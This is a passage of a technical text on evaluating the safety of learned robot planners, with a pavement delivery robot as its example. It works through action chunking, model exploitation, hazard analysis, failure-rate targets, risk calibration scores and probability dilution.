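The growth also disappears if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the expert's path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), who include two of the theorem's three authors, turn this into a practical method in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They also analyse action chunking, a remedy that needs no extra data. The policy issues several actions at once, and the machine executes them all before measuring its state again.

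It may seem odd that looking less often should help. Take a system with $a=0.9$ and a controller that adds $0.2x$. Suppose the controller's learned model has a factor of 0.6 where the true one is 0.9. The model then predicts a harmless overall factor of 0.8, while the true one is 1.1, and with a measurement at every step a deviation grows 117-fold in 50 steps. If the controller instead computes ten actions from its own forecast and executes them all, one chunk multiplies the deviation by

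$$3\times0.9^{10}-2\times0.8^{10}\approx0.83,$$

and five chunks shrink it to 0.40 of its original size. The planned actions fade as the forecast deviation fades, and the real system's own stability does the rest. In this example, chunks of two to seven steps are too short and chunks of eight or more work.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general result under three conditions. The real system must be open-loop stable, the policy must be stable when run on its own model (however inaccurate that model is), and the policies' slope must be limited. If the executed chunk is also long enough, the control error is at most a constant times the imitation error, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

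In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while predicting further ahead without executing the extra actions had little effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not open-loop stable, chunking failed badly. Chunking also keeps a robot from responding to outside disturbances until the chunk ends, a drawback the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes there are no such disturbances. On the delivery robot, ten steps last half a second, and a pedestrian can change course in that time.

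For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while the expert demonstrates. The machine executes the disturbed action, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended, so the data show how the expert recovers. They prove that when half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the control error grows at most linearly with the length of the task, provided the expert keeps the system stable, the noise is not too large, and everything varies smoothly. Model predictive control does not strictly meet the smoothness condition. On HalfCheetah, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as methods that need repeated rounds with the expert. Zhang and colleagues concede that such noise may not suit highly dexterous robots. It would also be hard to justify near pedestrians.

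### How an optimiser finds its model's mistakes

A planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose it compares 400 plans, the number Trevisan and colleagues' robot generates per cycle. Every plan has a real cost of 10, and each predicted cost has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 400 predictions is about three standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen plan has a predicted cost of about 7 and a real cost of 10.

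That does no harm while all plans are equally good. But suppose 200 plans run through familiar conditions, each with a real cost of 10 and a prediction error of 0.5, and another 200 run through unfamiliar conditions, each with a real cost of 12 and a prediction error of 2. On average, the lowest predicted cost is about 8.6 among the familiar plans and about 6.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner therefore usually picks an unfamiliar plan, whose real cost is 12, and a larger search makes this mistake more likely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalises exploitation as a "value inversion", in which the model ranks a worse plan above a better one, as it does here. *CriticJEPA* (2026) likens such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to fool a classifier.

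The measured gap between predicted and actual results varies. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), plans earned about 2.1 fewer units of reward than predicted at a horizon of 10 steps, and about 2.5 fewer at 30 steps. All the planners overestimated reward by similar amounts, and some overestimation was expected because the method fits its estimate of long-run value to the better outcomes. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, probably because the planner used a short horizon and replanned constantly.

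If a planner understates the risk of every plan equally, its ranking of the plans stays the same, but it will accept plans it should reject, because a chance constraint compares each plan's predicted risk with a fixed limit.

Averaging the predictions of several models reduces the noise that the search exploits. Using four models with independent errors halves that noise, which in the example brings the best-looking familiar and unfamiliar plans almost level at about 9.3. Pessimistic planning penalises uncertainty. With a single model and a penalty of two standard deviations, the familiar plan comes out at 9.6 and the unfamiliar one at 10.5, so the planner usually chooses correctly.

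In simulation, Evers and colleagues added ensembles of two, four and eight dynamics models to their baseline. The area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score, rose by 10%, 22% and 33%, respectively. Pessimism helped only on tasks that can end early. Too much pessimism was worse than a moderate amount. On a walking humanoid task, raising the penalty weight from 10 to 30 lowered the score, though it stayed higher than with no penalty.

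An ensemble can only reveal errors that its members do not share. Evers and colleagues trained all their dynamics models on the same trajectories, and they acknowledge that their formula understates the variance because it treats the estimates as independent. If those trajectories include no running children, every model may predict that a running child will move at a walking pace, and the planner will get no warning because the models agree.

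### Contact, hidden states, delay and unfamiliar surroundings

Most of these results assume that small changes have small effects, but contact breaks that assumption. Suppose the delivery robot drives along the edge of a 12 cm kerb. A sideways error of 1 mm can determine whether a wheel drops, so the error can grow from 1 mm to 12 cm in a single step. This 120-fold increase is about what 50 steps produce at $a=1.1$. A model that averages the two outcomes predicts a drop of 6 cm, which never happens. In the logs, prediction errors stay small for long stretches and jump at contact, and runs that start almost identically end in clearly different ways.

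Hidden states cause systematic errors that look random. Two patients may have the same glucose reading even though one received insulin half an hour ago and most of it has yet to act. A pump controller that uses only the reading gives both the same dose, which is too much for the patient who already received insulin. When a hidden state is the cause, the same measured state and action lead to different results, and the errors keep the same sign for a while and shrink once the model also receives recent history. A robot that learns from demonstrations may also stall where the expert paused, since its position doesn't indicate when to move on. Zhang and colleagues note that action chunking can prevent this.

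When computation is late, the machine acts on outdated information. At 10 m/s, a vehicle would travel 1.6 m during the 161 ms HyPlan takes per decision. Delay can also make good feedback unstable. If the controller for the system with $a=1.1$ computes its correction of $-0.3x$ from the state four steps earlier, the deviation still dies out, though very slowly. With a delay of five steps, it oscillates and grows. At 20 steps a second, the loop is therefore stable with a delay of 0.2 s but not 0.25 s. The symptom is weaving that gets worse when the processor is busy, often because more people are in view. It may not appear in a simulator that pauses until the planner finishes.

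States outside the training data are dangerous because errors lead to them and they cause further errors. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Look Before Leap*, describe how this arises during learning: each update to the policy changes which states the system visits, and the model may have little data on the new ones. Suppose the error in the one-line system is 0.01 on the intended path but increases by 0.2 for every unit of deviation. With $a=0.9$,

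$$x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+(0.01+0.2x_t)=1.1x_t+0.01,$$

so the deviation after 50 steps is 11.6 instead of 0.1, even though the machine itself is stable. Such a planner scores well on recorded data and starts each run normally. Its prediction errors then grow with the distance from the training data, a distance that a runtime monitor can try to detect. An evaluator can provoke the failure earlier by starting runs slightly off the usual path and checking whether the machine returns to it.

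## Setting the safety requirement

A testable safety requirement specifies the event to prevent, how often it may happen, and the conditions in which that limit applies. "The robot must not endanger pedestrians" is too vague, because an evaluator who starts the robot slightly off its usual path needs to know how large a deviation counts as a failure.

### From losses to hazards

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for working out what a requirement has to cover. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept, such as an injury or an undelivered parcel. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough. Designers can control how close and how fast a robot passes a pedestrian, but not whether the pedestrian stumbles.

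The delivery robot has at least three hazards: it comes too close to a person for its speed, it leaves the pavement for the road, or it blocks a crossing. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, for example that the robot must keep a distance that suits its speed. The analyst then maps the feedback loops and looks for four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the brake, they might be:

- The robot does not brake when a pedestrian steps into its path.
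- It brakes hard with someone walking close behind.
- It brakes too late because the planner overran its 50 ms.
- It releases the brake too soon, or holds it so long that it is stranded on a crossing.

The last step is to ask why each might happen. Even if no part is broken, the planner's forecast may be too narrow for children, or a parked van may hide the pedestrian.

Older methods deal mainly with component failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes two. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with each part and traces the consequences of its failure, while a fault tree starts with an accident and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. Fault trees can also be used to calculate the probability of the accident. For example, a contact might require two sensors to miss the same pedestrian. If each misses one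 pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss on one pass in a million. But if low sun blinds both sensors on one pass in 10,000, the true rate is at least 100 times as high. The FAA therefore recommends separate studies of common causes, such as fire, lightning and maintenance errors.

Leveson and Thomas object that software does not fail at random the way a worn bearing does. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software registered this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 m above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signal.

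According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found every cause in comparative studies that the older methods found, and many more. Leveson developed STPA and both advocate it, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. STPA does not give probabilities. It could reveal that low sun blinds both sensors, but not how often this happens. An evaluator can use STPA to decide what to test, and keep fault trees for hardware with known failure rates.

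### The operating domain

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles leaves the manufacturer to define the operating domain. The vehicle must detect conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light and type of road, anticipate when it will leave the domain, and bring itself to a safe stop at the boundary. The regulation covers road vehicles, but most of these conditions also apply to a pavement robot.

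A usable definition has numbers in it, such as "less than 2 mm of rain an hour" rather than "good weather", which is open to argument. The delivery robot's domain might also specify one district, pavements at least 4 m wide and a top speed of 1.5 m/s.

If wet evenings are in the domain, the robot should meet its risk limit on a wet evening, not just on average over the year. The FAA similarly advises that engineers calculating a failure probability should usually treat conditions the aeroplane is meant to handle, such as instrument flying, as certain to occur. Excluding wet evenings from the domain makes the limit easier to meet, but when rain starts, the robot must then detect it and get out of people's way.

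### Writing the requirement as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its formulas are built from inequalities using "and", "or" and "not", along with temporal operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". Corso and colleagues explain that these formulas are less ambiguous than ordinary language and that a computer can check them against a recorded run.

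Suppose the delivery robot must never touch a pedestrian, and must slow to 0.3 m/s or less whenever the gap is under 0.5 m. For a two-second pass, with gap $d$ in metres and speed $v$ in metres per second, the requirement is

$$\varphi=\Box_{[0,2]}\Big(d>0\ \wedge\ \big(d\ge 0.5\ \vee\ v\le 0.3\big)\Big).$$

Robustness measures how much room a run has to spare in satisfying the formula. An inequality's robustness is its margin, such as $d-0.5$. The robustness of an "or" is the larger of its two parts' values, that of an "and" is the smaller, and that of an "always" is the smallest value over the whole period. In the invented run below, a pedestrian moves towards the robot and then away.

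| Time (s) | Gap $d$ | Speed $v$ | $d-0.5$ | $0.3-v$ | Robustness at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The run has a robustness of −0.1. A negative value means that the run broke the requirement, in this case because the robot was too close for its speed at 1.0 s. A test that counted only contacts would have passed the run, because the recorded gap never fell below 0.3 m.

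Changing the units changes the size of the robustness but not its sign. The formula compares metres with metres per second, and measuring speed in centimetres per second instead would make the speed margins 100 times larger. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the result. Rescaling the variables helps if the evaluator knows their ranges.

### Where tolerable failure rates come from

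Aviation has the best-known numerical targets. The FAA grades failures of aeroplane systems by their effects and gives an acceptable average rate for each grade:

| Class | Typical effect on people | Highest acceptable rate, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
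| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They later assumed that an aeroplane has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

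$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It adds that the figures are not accident-rate goals, that a calculation alone is not enough, and that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be. Predictions of rare failures can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery that its manufacturer expected to vent hot gas once per 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A planner's errors are even harder to predict, since nobody has failure statistics for a forecast that is too narrow.

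The unit of the limit also matters. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight, because averaging over hours of cruising would make the risk look smaller. The delivery robot needs a limit per pass for the same reason, since it may spend most of each hour on empty pavement.

Functional-safety standards, such as IEC 61508 for industrial control systems and ISO 26262 for cars, assign integrity levels to safety functions. The more the design relies on a function to prevent harm, the higher its level and the stricter the rules for developing and testing it. ISO 26262 derives the level from the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could still avoid it. The last factor is hard to apply to a pavement robot, which has no driver to take over and cannot count on a toddler to step aside. More generally,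 the standards limit the rate of random hardware failures but regulate software mainly through rules for its development. A team can follow every rule and still produce a planner that misjudges children, and the integrity level gives no estimate of how often the planner will do so.

Human performance is a more intuitive target. The European Union tells manufacturers to base their acceptance criteria on accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, where these are available. A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. This standard is also harder to measure, because accident statistics rarely separate careful drivers from the rest and often omit minor collisions.

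The comparison between robots and human couriers must also use the same operating conditions. Suppose couriers make three quarters of their passes in dry daylight, where they touch 4 people per million passes, and touch 28 per million in other conditions, for an overall rate of 10 per million. A robot that works only in dry daylight and touches 6 per million would look 40% better than the couriers overall, but its rate would be 50% higher than theirs in the same conditions.

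### From one pass to 1,000 robot-years

At 1,000 passes a day, the delivery robot's predicted risk of 3.2 in 100,000 per pass means about one contact a month. A fleet of 100 such robots would touch about three people a day.

Suppose the operator will accept one contact per 1,000 robot-years. The limit per pass is then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000\times 365\times 1{,}000}\approx 2.7\times 10^{-9},$$

or nearly 12,000 times lower than the predicted risk. With a Gaussian forecast, that takes a margin of about 5.8 standard deviations. At the present standard deviation of 0.5 m, the robot would have to pass at 2.9 m instead of 2 m. Better data would help, but not enough: even if the developers removed all uncertainty about the model, the pedestrian's random sway of 0.4 m would leave a margin of five standard deviations, and the risk would still be about 100 times too high.

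The Gaussian assumption is also untested at 5.8 standard deviations. If it held, a deviation that large towards the robot would occur about once in 365 million passes, so checking it would require recording hundreds of millions of passes. Small forecast errors also matter more at that distance. The error from the UAMDP trading test, which raised the risk twelvefold at four standard deviations, raises it more than 150-fold at 5.8.

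The operator therefore cannot justify such a limit from the forecast alone. If a separate emergency brake had to make up the difference, it could fail at most about once in every 12,000 times it was needed. This figure assumes that the brake's failures are independent of the planner's.

### From time steps to missions

A limit per time step is not a limit per mission. If step $i$ has a failure probability of $p_i$, then

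$$\max_i p_i\ \le\ \Pr(\text{failure at one or more steps})\ \le\ \sum_i p_i.$$

The left-hand side is exact if every run that fails at any step also fails at the riskiest one, and the right-hand side is exact if no run fails at more than one step. If failures at different steps are independent, the probability that a run fails is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, which lies between the two.

A two-second pass has 40 steps. The planner could keep the sum of their risks within 3.2 in 100,000 by allowing each step an equal share, 8 in 10 million. Each step then needs a clearance of 4.8 standard deviations, or 2.4 m. If a pedestrian who is in the way at one step is in the way at every step, 2 m is enough. Frey and colleagues describe a less wasteful scheme, risk allocation, which divides the total unequally and can give the largest shares to the most dangerous steps.

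They also measured how much simple addition can overestimate risk. For 50 plans in which a simulated car steered around obstacles, the average collision risk was 3.2% across 1,000 simulated runs per plan, whereas addition gave about 52%. For 100 riskier plans, the simulated average was 26% and addition gave more than 300%. For each interval, their own method counts only the probability that the car enters an obstacle after starting the interval clear of it. On the 50 plans, its estimates were 0.6 percentage points too high on average, but for 14% of the plans they were more than 5% below the simulated risk, so the method does not guarantee an upper limit.

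The sampling rate determines how large a violation can go unrecorded between two samples. In the run above, the recorded gap was 0.4 m at 1.0 s and 0.3 m at 1.5 s. If the gap can change at up to 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking speed, it could have shrunk to zero and opened again in that half second. With 20 samples a second, the gap can drop at most 3.5 cm below the recorded values between samples, so there was no contact if every recorded gap exceeds 3.5 cm.

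Adding the risk of each pass over a day gives the exact expected number of contacts, 0.032, even if the passes are correlated. The chance of at least one contact that day does depend on correlation. It is about 3.1% if the passes are independent. If all the risk fell on one day in 100, that day would average 3.2 contacts, but the chance of a contact on any given day would be just under 1%. A requirement should therefore state whether it limits the number of contacts or the number of days with a contact.

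### Failure probability, CVaR and severity

A limit on failure probability is easy to state and check but ignores severity. Severity-weighted risk multiplies the probability of each outcome by a measure of its harm and sums the products. The choice of measure can change which plan looks safer. In the earlier comparison, plan A had a 10% chance of a light brush at 0.3 m/s and plan B had a 1% chance of a hard collision at 2.0 m/s. Weighted by impact speed, A scores 0.03 and B scores 0.02, so B looks safer. Weighted by the square of the speed, which is proportional to impact energy, A scores 0.009 and B scores 0.04, so A looks safer.

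CVaR seems to avoid the choice of weights by looking only at the worst cases. But when a loss $Z$ is zero except in a failure, and failures are rarer than the tail fraction $1-\beta$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{1-\beta}.$$

CVaR is then the severity-weighted risk divided by a constant, so it ranks designs in the same order. At 2.7 failures in a billion, this holds for any practical tail fraction. A CVaR limit on the safety margin, like the one Enwerem and colleagues used, does add information because the margin also reflects near misses.

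The aviation table suggests that it is more practical to set a separate limit for each class of harm. The delivery robot could have one limit for light contacts and a much stricter one for collisions that injure. The operator then could not offset an injury by preventing many light contacts, as a single weighted total would allow. Someone still has to decide how much stricter the second limit should be.

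### The cost of excessive caution

A robot that never moves will never hit anyone, so a limit on contacts alone rewards timidity. The European Union requires automated vehicles to give the highest priority to protecting human life, but also to adapt to traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. For the delivery robot, a second formula can cover this: whenever it enters a crossing, it must satisfy

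$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}(\text{robot clear of the crossing}).$$

The ten-second deadline makes the formula testable. Without it, a recording of a stationary robot could never prove a violation, because the robot might still move after the recording ends.

Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Suppose the operator raises the clearance to 2.9 m, and on 5% of passes the pavement is too narrow, so the robot waits 20 seconds for the pedestrian to go by. The robot then makes 50 such waits a day, for a total of about 17 minutes. An evaluator should measure contacts and delays with the same settings, because a developer could otherwise report the contact rate from a cautious version and the delivery times from a less cautious one.

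A robot can also cause injuries by waiting. If it stops on a dropped kerb, it may force a wheelchair user into the road, and an injury there should count as a failure even though the robot never touched anyone.

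## Checking predicted risks against what happens

A planner that keeps its predicted risk below a limit meets the requirement only if the prediction matches what happens. An evaluator can check this in four steps:

1. Before each pass, log the predicted probability of a stated event for the plan the robot is about to execute.
2. Afterwards, record whether the event happened, using the same definition of it.
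3. Group passes with similar predicted risks, and compare the expected number of events in each group with the observed number.
4. Summarise the match with a score.

Contact is too rare to use for a first check, so the invented log below uses a more common event, a gap to the pedestrian of less than 0.5 m.

| Predicted risk | Passes | Expected events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 24 |
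| About 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 18 |
| About 10% | 500 | 50 | 40 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 73 | 82 |

Overall the planner looks about right, with 82 events against 73 predicted. But the passes it rated safest had 24 events against 8 predicted, a difference chance could hardly explain. The total partly hides this excess because the riskiest passes had only 40 events against 50 predicted, a shortfall that could be due to chance. The safest group matters most because the planner accepts nearly every plan in it.

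Each pass counts as one observation because the 40 forecasts the robot makes during it concern the same pedestrian and so are not independent.

### Scores for probabilities and positions

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss penalises the logarithm of the probability that the planner gave to what actually happened:

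$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(p_i-c_i)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[c_i\ln p_i+(1-c_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Suppose the planner predicts risks of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60% for four passes, and the event happens only on the last. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16)/4 = 0.055, and the log loss is 0.24. If the last prediction had been 1%, the Brier score would have been 0.26 and the log loss 1.26. At 0.01%, the Brier score would still be 0.26, but the log loss would be 2.41. Log loss has no upper limit, so it heavily penalizes a planner for predicting a near-zero risk of an event that then happens.

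Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an event has true probability $q$ and the planner predicts $p$, the expected Brier score is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$, which is lowest when $p=q$.

For predicted positions, interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals. If 183 of 200 pedestrians end up inside their 95% intervals, coverage is 91.5%. Correct intervals would contain about 190, give or take three, so these intervals are probably too narrow. Coverage does not reward precision, since intervals as wide as the street would contain every pedestrian.

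The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) compares the size of an error with the stated uncertainty:

$$\text{NEES}=e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e,$$

where $e$ is the error and $\Sigma$ the stated covariance matrix. Suppose the stated standard deviations are 0.5 m sideways and 0.3 m along the path, with no correlation, and the pedestrian turns out to be 0.6 m and 0.3 m away from the prediction. The NEES is (0.6/0.5)² + (0.3/0.3)² = 2.44. For correct Gaussian forecasts the average equals the number of dimensions, here two, and about 5% of values exceed 6. A higher average means that the forecasts are overconfident, and a lower one that they are underconfident.

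### What an average score hides

Suppose contacts occur on 37 in 100,000 passes and the planner predicts 3.2 in 100,000, the twelvefold error that a slightly poor 95% interval could hide. The correct prediction would have an expected Brier score of about 0.00037, and the planner's error raises that by 0.03%, too little to notice. The same error raises expected log loss by 17%, which makes it easier to detect.

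Even log loss penalizes overconfidence only if the log contains a contact. At the true rate, there is a 69% chance that 1,000 passes include no contacts, in which case the overconfident planner scores better on both measures. An evaluator therefore needs the counts for each risk group as well as the average, and enough passes to expect several contacts in the groups that matter.

### From recordings to closed loop

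A planner's predicted risks may match the outcomes in a set of recordings but still be wrong once the planner is in control, because its actions change which states it encounters and how people react. The planner also tends to choose plans whose risk it has underestimated, so the logged risks of the chosen plans can be too low even if the estimates for all plans are right on average.

Replanning also makes the log harder to interpret. The robot replaces its plan every 50 ms, so a close approach two seconds after a forecast also reflects 39 later decisions. Scoring only the predicted risk of the next step avoids this problem but leaves the longer forecasts unchecked.

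Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, add that open-loop driving tests return the car to its recorded position at every step, so the effects of a bad decision cannot accumulate. They compared two learned predictors in closed-loop simulation with other vehicles that reacted. Trajectron++ treats each detected object's type as known, while HAICU can also use the probability that it is, say, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Both fed the same planner, as did a simple forecast of constant velocity. These are the results with an eight-second horizon:

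| Predictor | Position error | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Closed-loop score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 1.95 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 3.29 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 1,720 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Negative log-likelihood is the counterpart of log loss for continuous quantities. Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the predicted distribution matters more for planning than the accuracy of the predicted position. HAICU's better driving results than Trajectron++ fit that conclusion, but the constant-velocity forecast also beat Trajectron++ despite having by far the worst likelihood. The two learned predictors also had the same calibration error. The driving data contained no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use the information that distinguishes it from the other predictors. The study does support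 the narrower point that position error on recordings is a poor guide to driving performance, since the predictor that led to the best driving had the largest position error.

When Shah and colleagues divided HAICU's predicted variances by three, the closed-loop score was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the original variances. Multiplying the variances by five lowered the score to 0.64. With standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05, the gain from smaller variances could be due to chance.

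Closed-loop training can reduce the mismatch. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that a predictor trained in closed loop had fewer collisions than one trained in open loop when the simulation updated the scene more often than once every two seconds.

### Probability dilution

Overstating uncertainty can slow a planner down, and it can also be dangerous. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain why in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. Operators track two satellites, estimate how close they will pass, and compute a probability of collision. Past a certain point, worse tracking data lowers that probability, an effect called probability dilution.

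Let $R$ be the combined radius of the two objects and $S$ the standard deviation of their estimated separation in each direction across the line of approach. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability is

$$P=1-\exp\left(-\frac{R^2}{2S^2}\right).$$

This is the highest value that any estimate can produce at that data quality. When $S$ is ten times $R$, which Balch and colleagues describe as common, $P$ is 0.5%, so the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss, even if they are about to collide. A group at NASA treated probabilities above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. With that threshold, an operator would flag 91% of real head-on collisions when $S/R=10$, 65% when $S/R=20$, and none when $S/R$ exceeds 33.74.

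The same formula applies to a robot that expects to meet a pedestrian head-on. With a combined radius of 0.4 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the computed risk is 27%. With a standard deviation of 2 m, it is 2%, and a planner with a 5% limit would keep driving. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 m, the computed risk cannot exceed 5%, whatever the robot measures. This dilution requires a collision region of limited size, so it does not affect the calculation behind the delivery robot's 3.2 in 100,000, which counts every deviation of more than 2 m towards the robot as a contact, including those that would carry the pedestrian past it.

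Whether a low predicted risk is misleading depends on the kind of uncertainty behind it. If two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushes one in a random direction, a stronger push makes a miss more likely. That uncertainty is aleatory. Uncertainty from poor tracking data is epistemic, and worse data can lower the predicted risk without making a miss more likely.

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Let $\theta$ be the true value of an unknown quantity, and suppose that an analyst uses data $x$ to compute a bounded probability density for it. Then for any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ and satisfies

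$$\Pr\big(\text{the analyst gives } A \text{ a probability of at least } 1-\alpha\big)\ge p.$$

The proof of the false confidence theorem uses a neighbourhood of the true value small enough that the density gives it a probability of at most $\alpha$. The region outside the neighbourhood then has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, even though it does not contain the true value.

Balch and colleagues conclude that Bayesians are wrong to assign probabilities to fixed but unknown facts, which goes further than the theorem requires. The set in the proof depends on the true value, and they accept that analysts must check case by case whether any affected claim is of practical interest. "The satellites will miss" is such a claim. A Bayesian could reply that the low probabilities may be well calibrated. If 1,000 poorly tracked pairs each get a collision probability of 0.5% and five collide, the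 forecasts were right on average but didn't help identify those five. An evaluator should therefore check both whether predicted risks match observed frequencies and what share of actual contacts followed a high predicted risk.

### A simulated robot in a crowded corridor

In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) attribute a robot's failures to probability dilution. Their planner extends the MPPI method of Trevisan and colleagues to include uncertainty about the robot's own position. In simulation, the robot drove 36 m along a featureless corridor, 6 m wide, through crowds of three densities, with at least 100 runs per setting.

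Serfling and colleagues deliberately inflated or shrunk the uncertainty of both the pedestrian forecasts and the robot's localisation, and used the NEES to check that the changes had taken effect. At each time step they compared the predicted risk for the next step with what happened. A step counted as a collision if the centres of the robot and a pedestrian were less than 0.8 m apart. The results for the densest crowd were:

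| Forecast uncertainty | Localisation uncertainty | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted risk | Steps in collision | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | Shrunk | 95.4% | 1.59% | 4.06% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Inflated | Inflated | 67.3% | 0.76% | 4.83% | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| Shrunk | Shrunk | 87.7% | 0.09% | 4.82% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Shrunk | Inflated | 47.3% | 0.04% | 5.31% | 0.053 | 1.16 |

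With default settings, 78.0% of runs reached the goal, compared with 50.4% for Trevisan and colleagues' planner. A run counted as successful if it came within 2 m of the goal, even if collisions occurred. For this comparison, Serfling and colleagues averaged collision rates over successful runs only, which leaves out the runs that went worst.

They base their case for dilution on the top two rows. When both uncertainties were inflated, predicted risk halved, the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, and the success rate fell by 28 percentage points. They argue that this spreads the probability so thinly that the risk falls below the planner's threshold.

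The bottom two rows do not fit that account well. Inflating the localisation uncertainty cut success by 40 points even when the forecast uncertainty was shrunk. Inflating the forecast uncertainty raised success whether or not localisation uncertainty was also inflated, so the harm came with the localisation setting. However, predicted risk halved each time localisation uncertainty went up, so dilution from that source alone remains possible.

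Another possible cause is that Serfling and colleagues inflated localisation uncertainty by raising the motion-noise settings of the localisation program, which can make the position estimate worse. However, at least 98% of runs succeeded in the sparsest crowd under all four settings, so a worse position estimate would have to matter mainly in denser crowds. The risk formula, as printed, is also a possible cause. For the next step, it samples points only within about 0.4 m of the robot's expected position. For points that close, more uncertainty about the robot's position generally lowers the computed chance that the robot covers them. The estimated risk would then fall even where the true risk rises.

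The threshold explanation also has a problem, because Serfling and colleagues use the threshold $\sigma$, which they set to 0.95, inconsistently. Their equation 4 limits the collision probability to $1-\sigma$, or 5%, but equation 16 rejects a simulated path only if its collision probability exceeds $\sigma$, or 95%. If the program follows equation 16, the hard limit almost never applies, and any effect of dilution must come through the separate penalty the planner adds for risk.

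Predicted risk was below the observed collision rate in all 12 combinations of crowd and setting. In the dense crowd, even the most cautious setting underestimated the rate by a factor of about 2.6, so inflated position uncertainty did not produce cautious collision estimates. Part of the gap may arise because the planner computes the risk that a pedestrian's centre falls inside a square 0.8 m wide, whereas collisions are recorded within a circle of radius 0.8 m, which has about three times the area.

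The Brier scores look good on their own, but not in comparison with a trivial forecast. A planner that always predicted zero risk would have a Brier score equal to the collision rate. In the bottom row, that score would be 0.0531, and the actual planner scored 0.0530.

### Conformal prediction

For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend a manoeuvre whenever the regions that probably contain the two objects overlap. Worse data enlarges the regions and leads to more manoeuvres, so ignorance no longer looks like safety. Conformal prediction builds a similar region from recorded errors, without assuming that they are Gaussian. For the delivery robot it works as follows:

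1. Fix the pedestrian predictor and choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$.
2. Record $N$ passes that played no part in training the predictor. For each, note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort these distances and take the $k$-th smallest as the radius, where $k=\lceil(N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. On a new pass, draw a tube of that radius around the predicted path and plan a route that stays clear of it.

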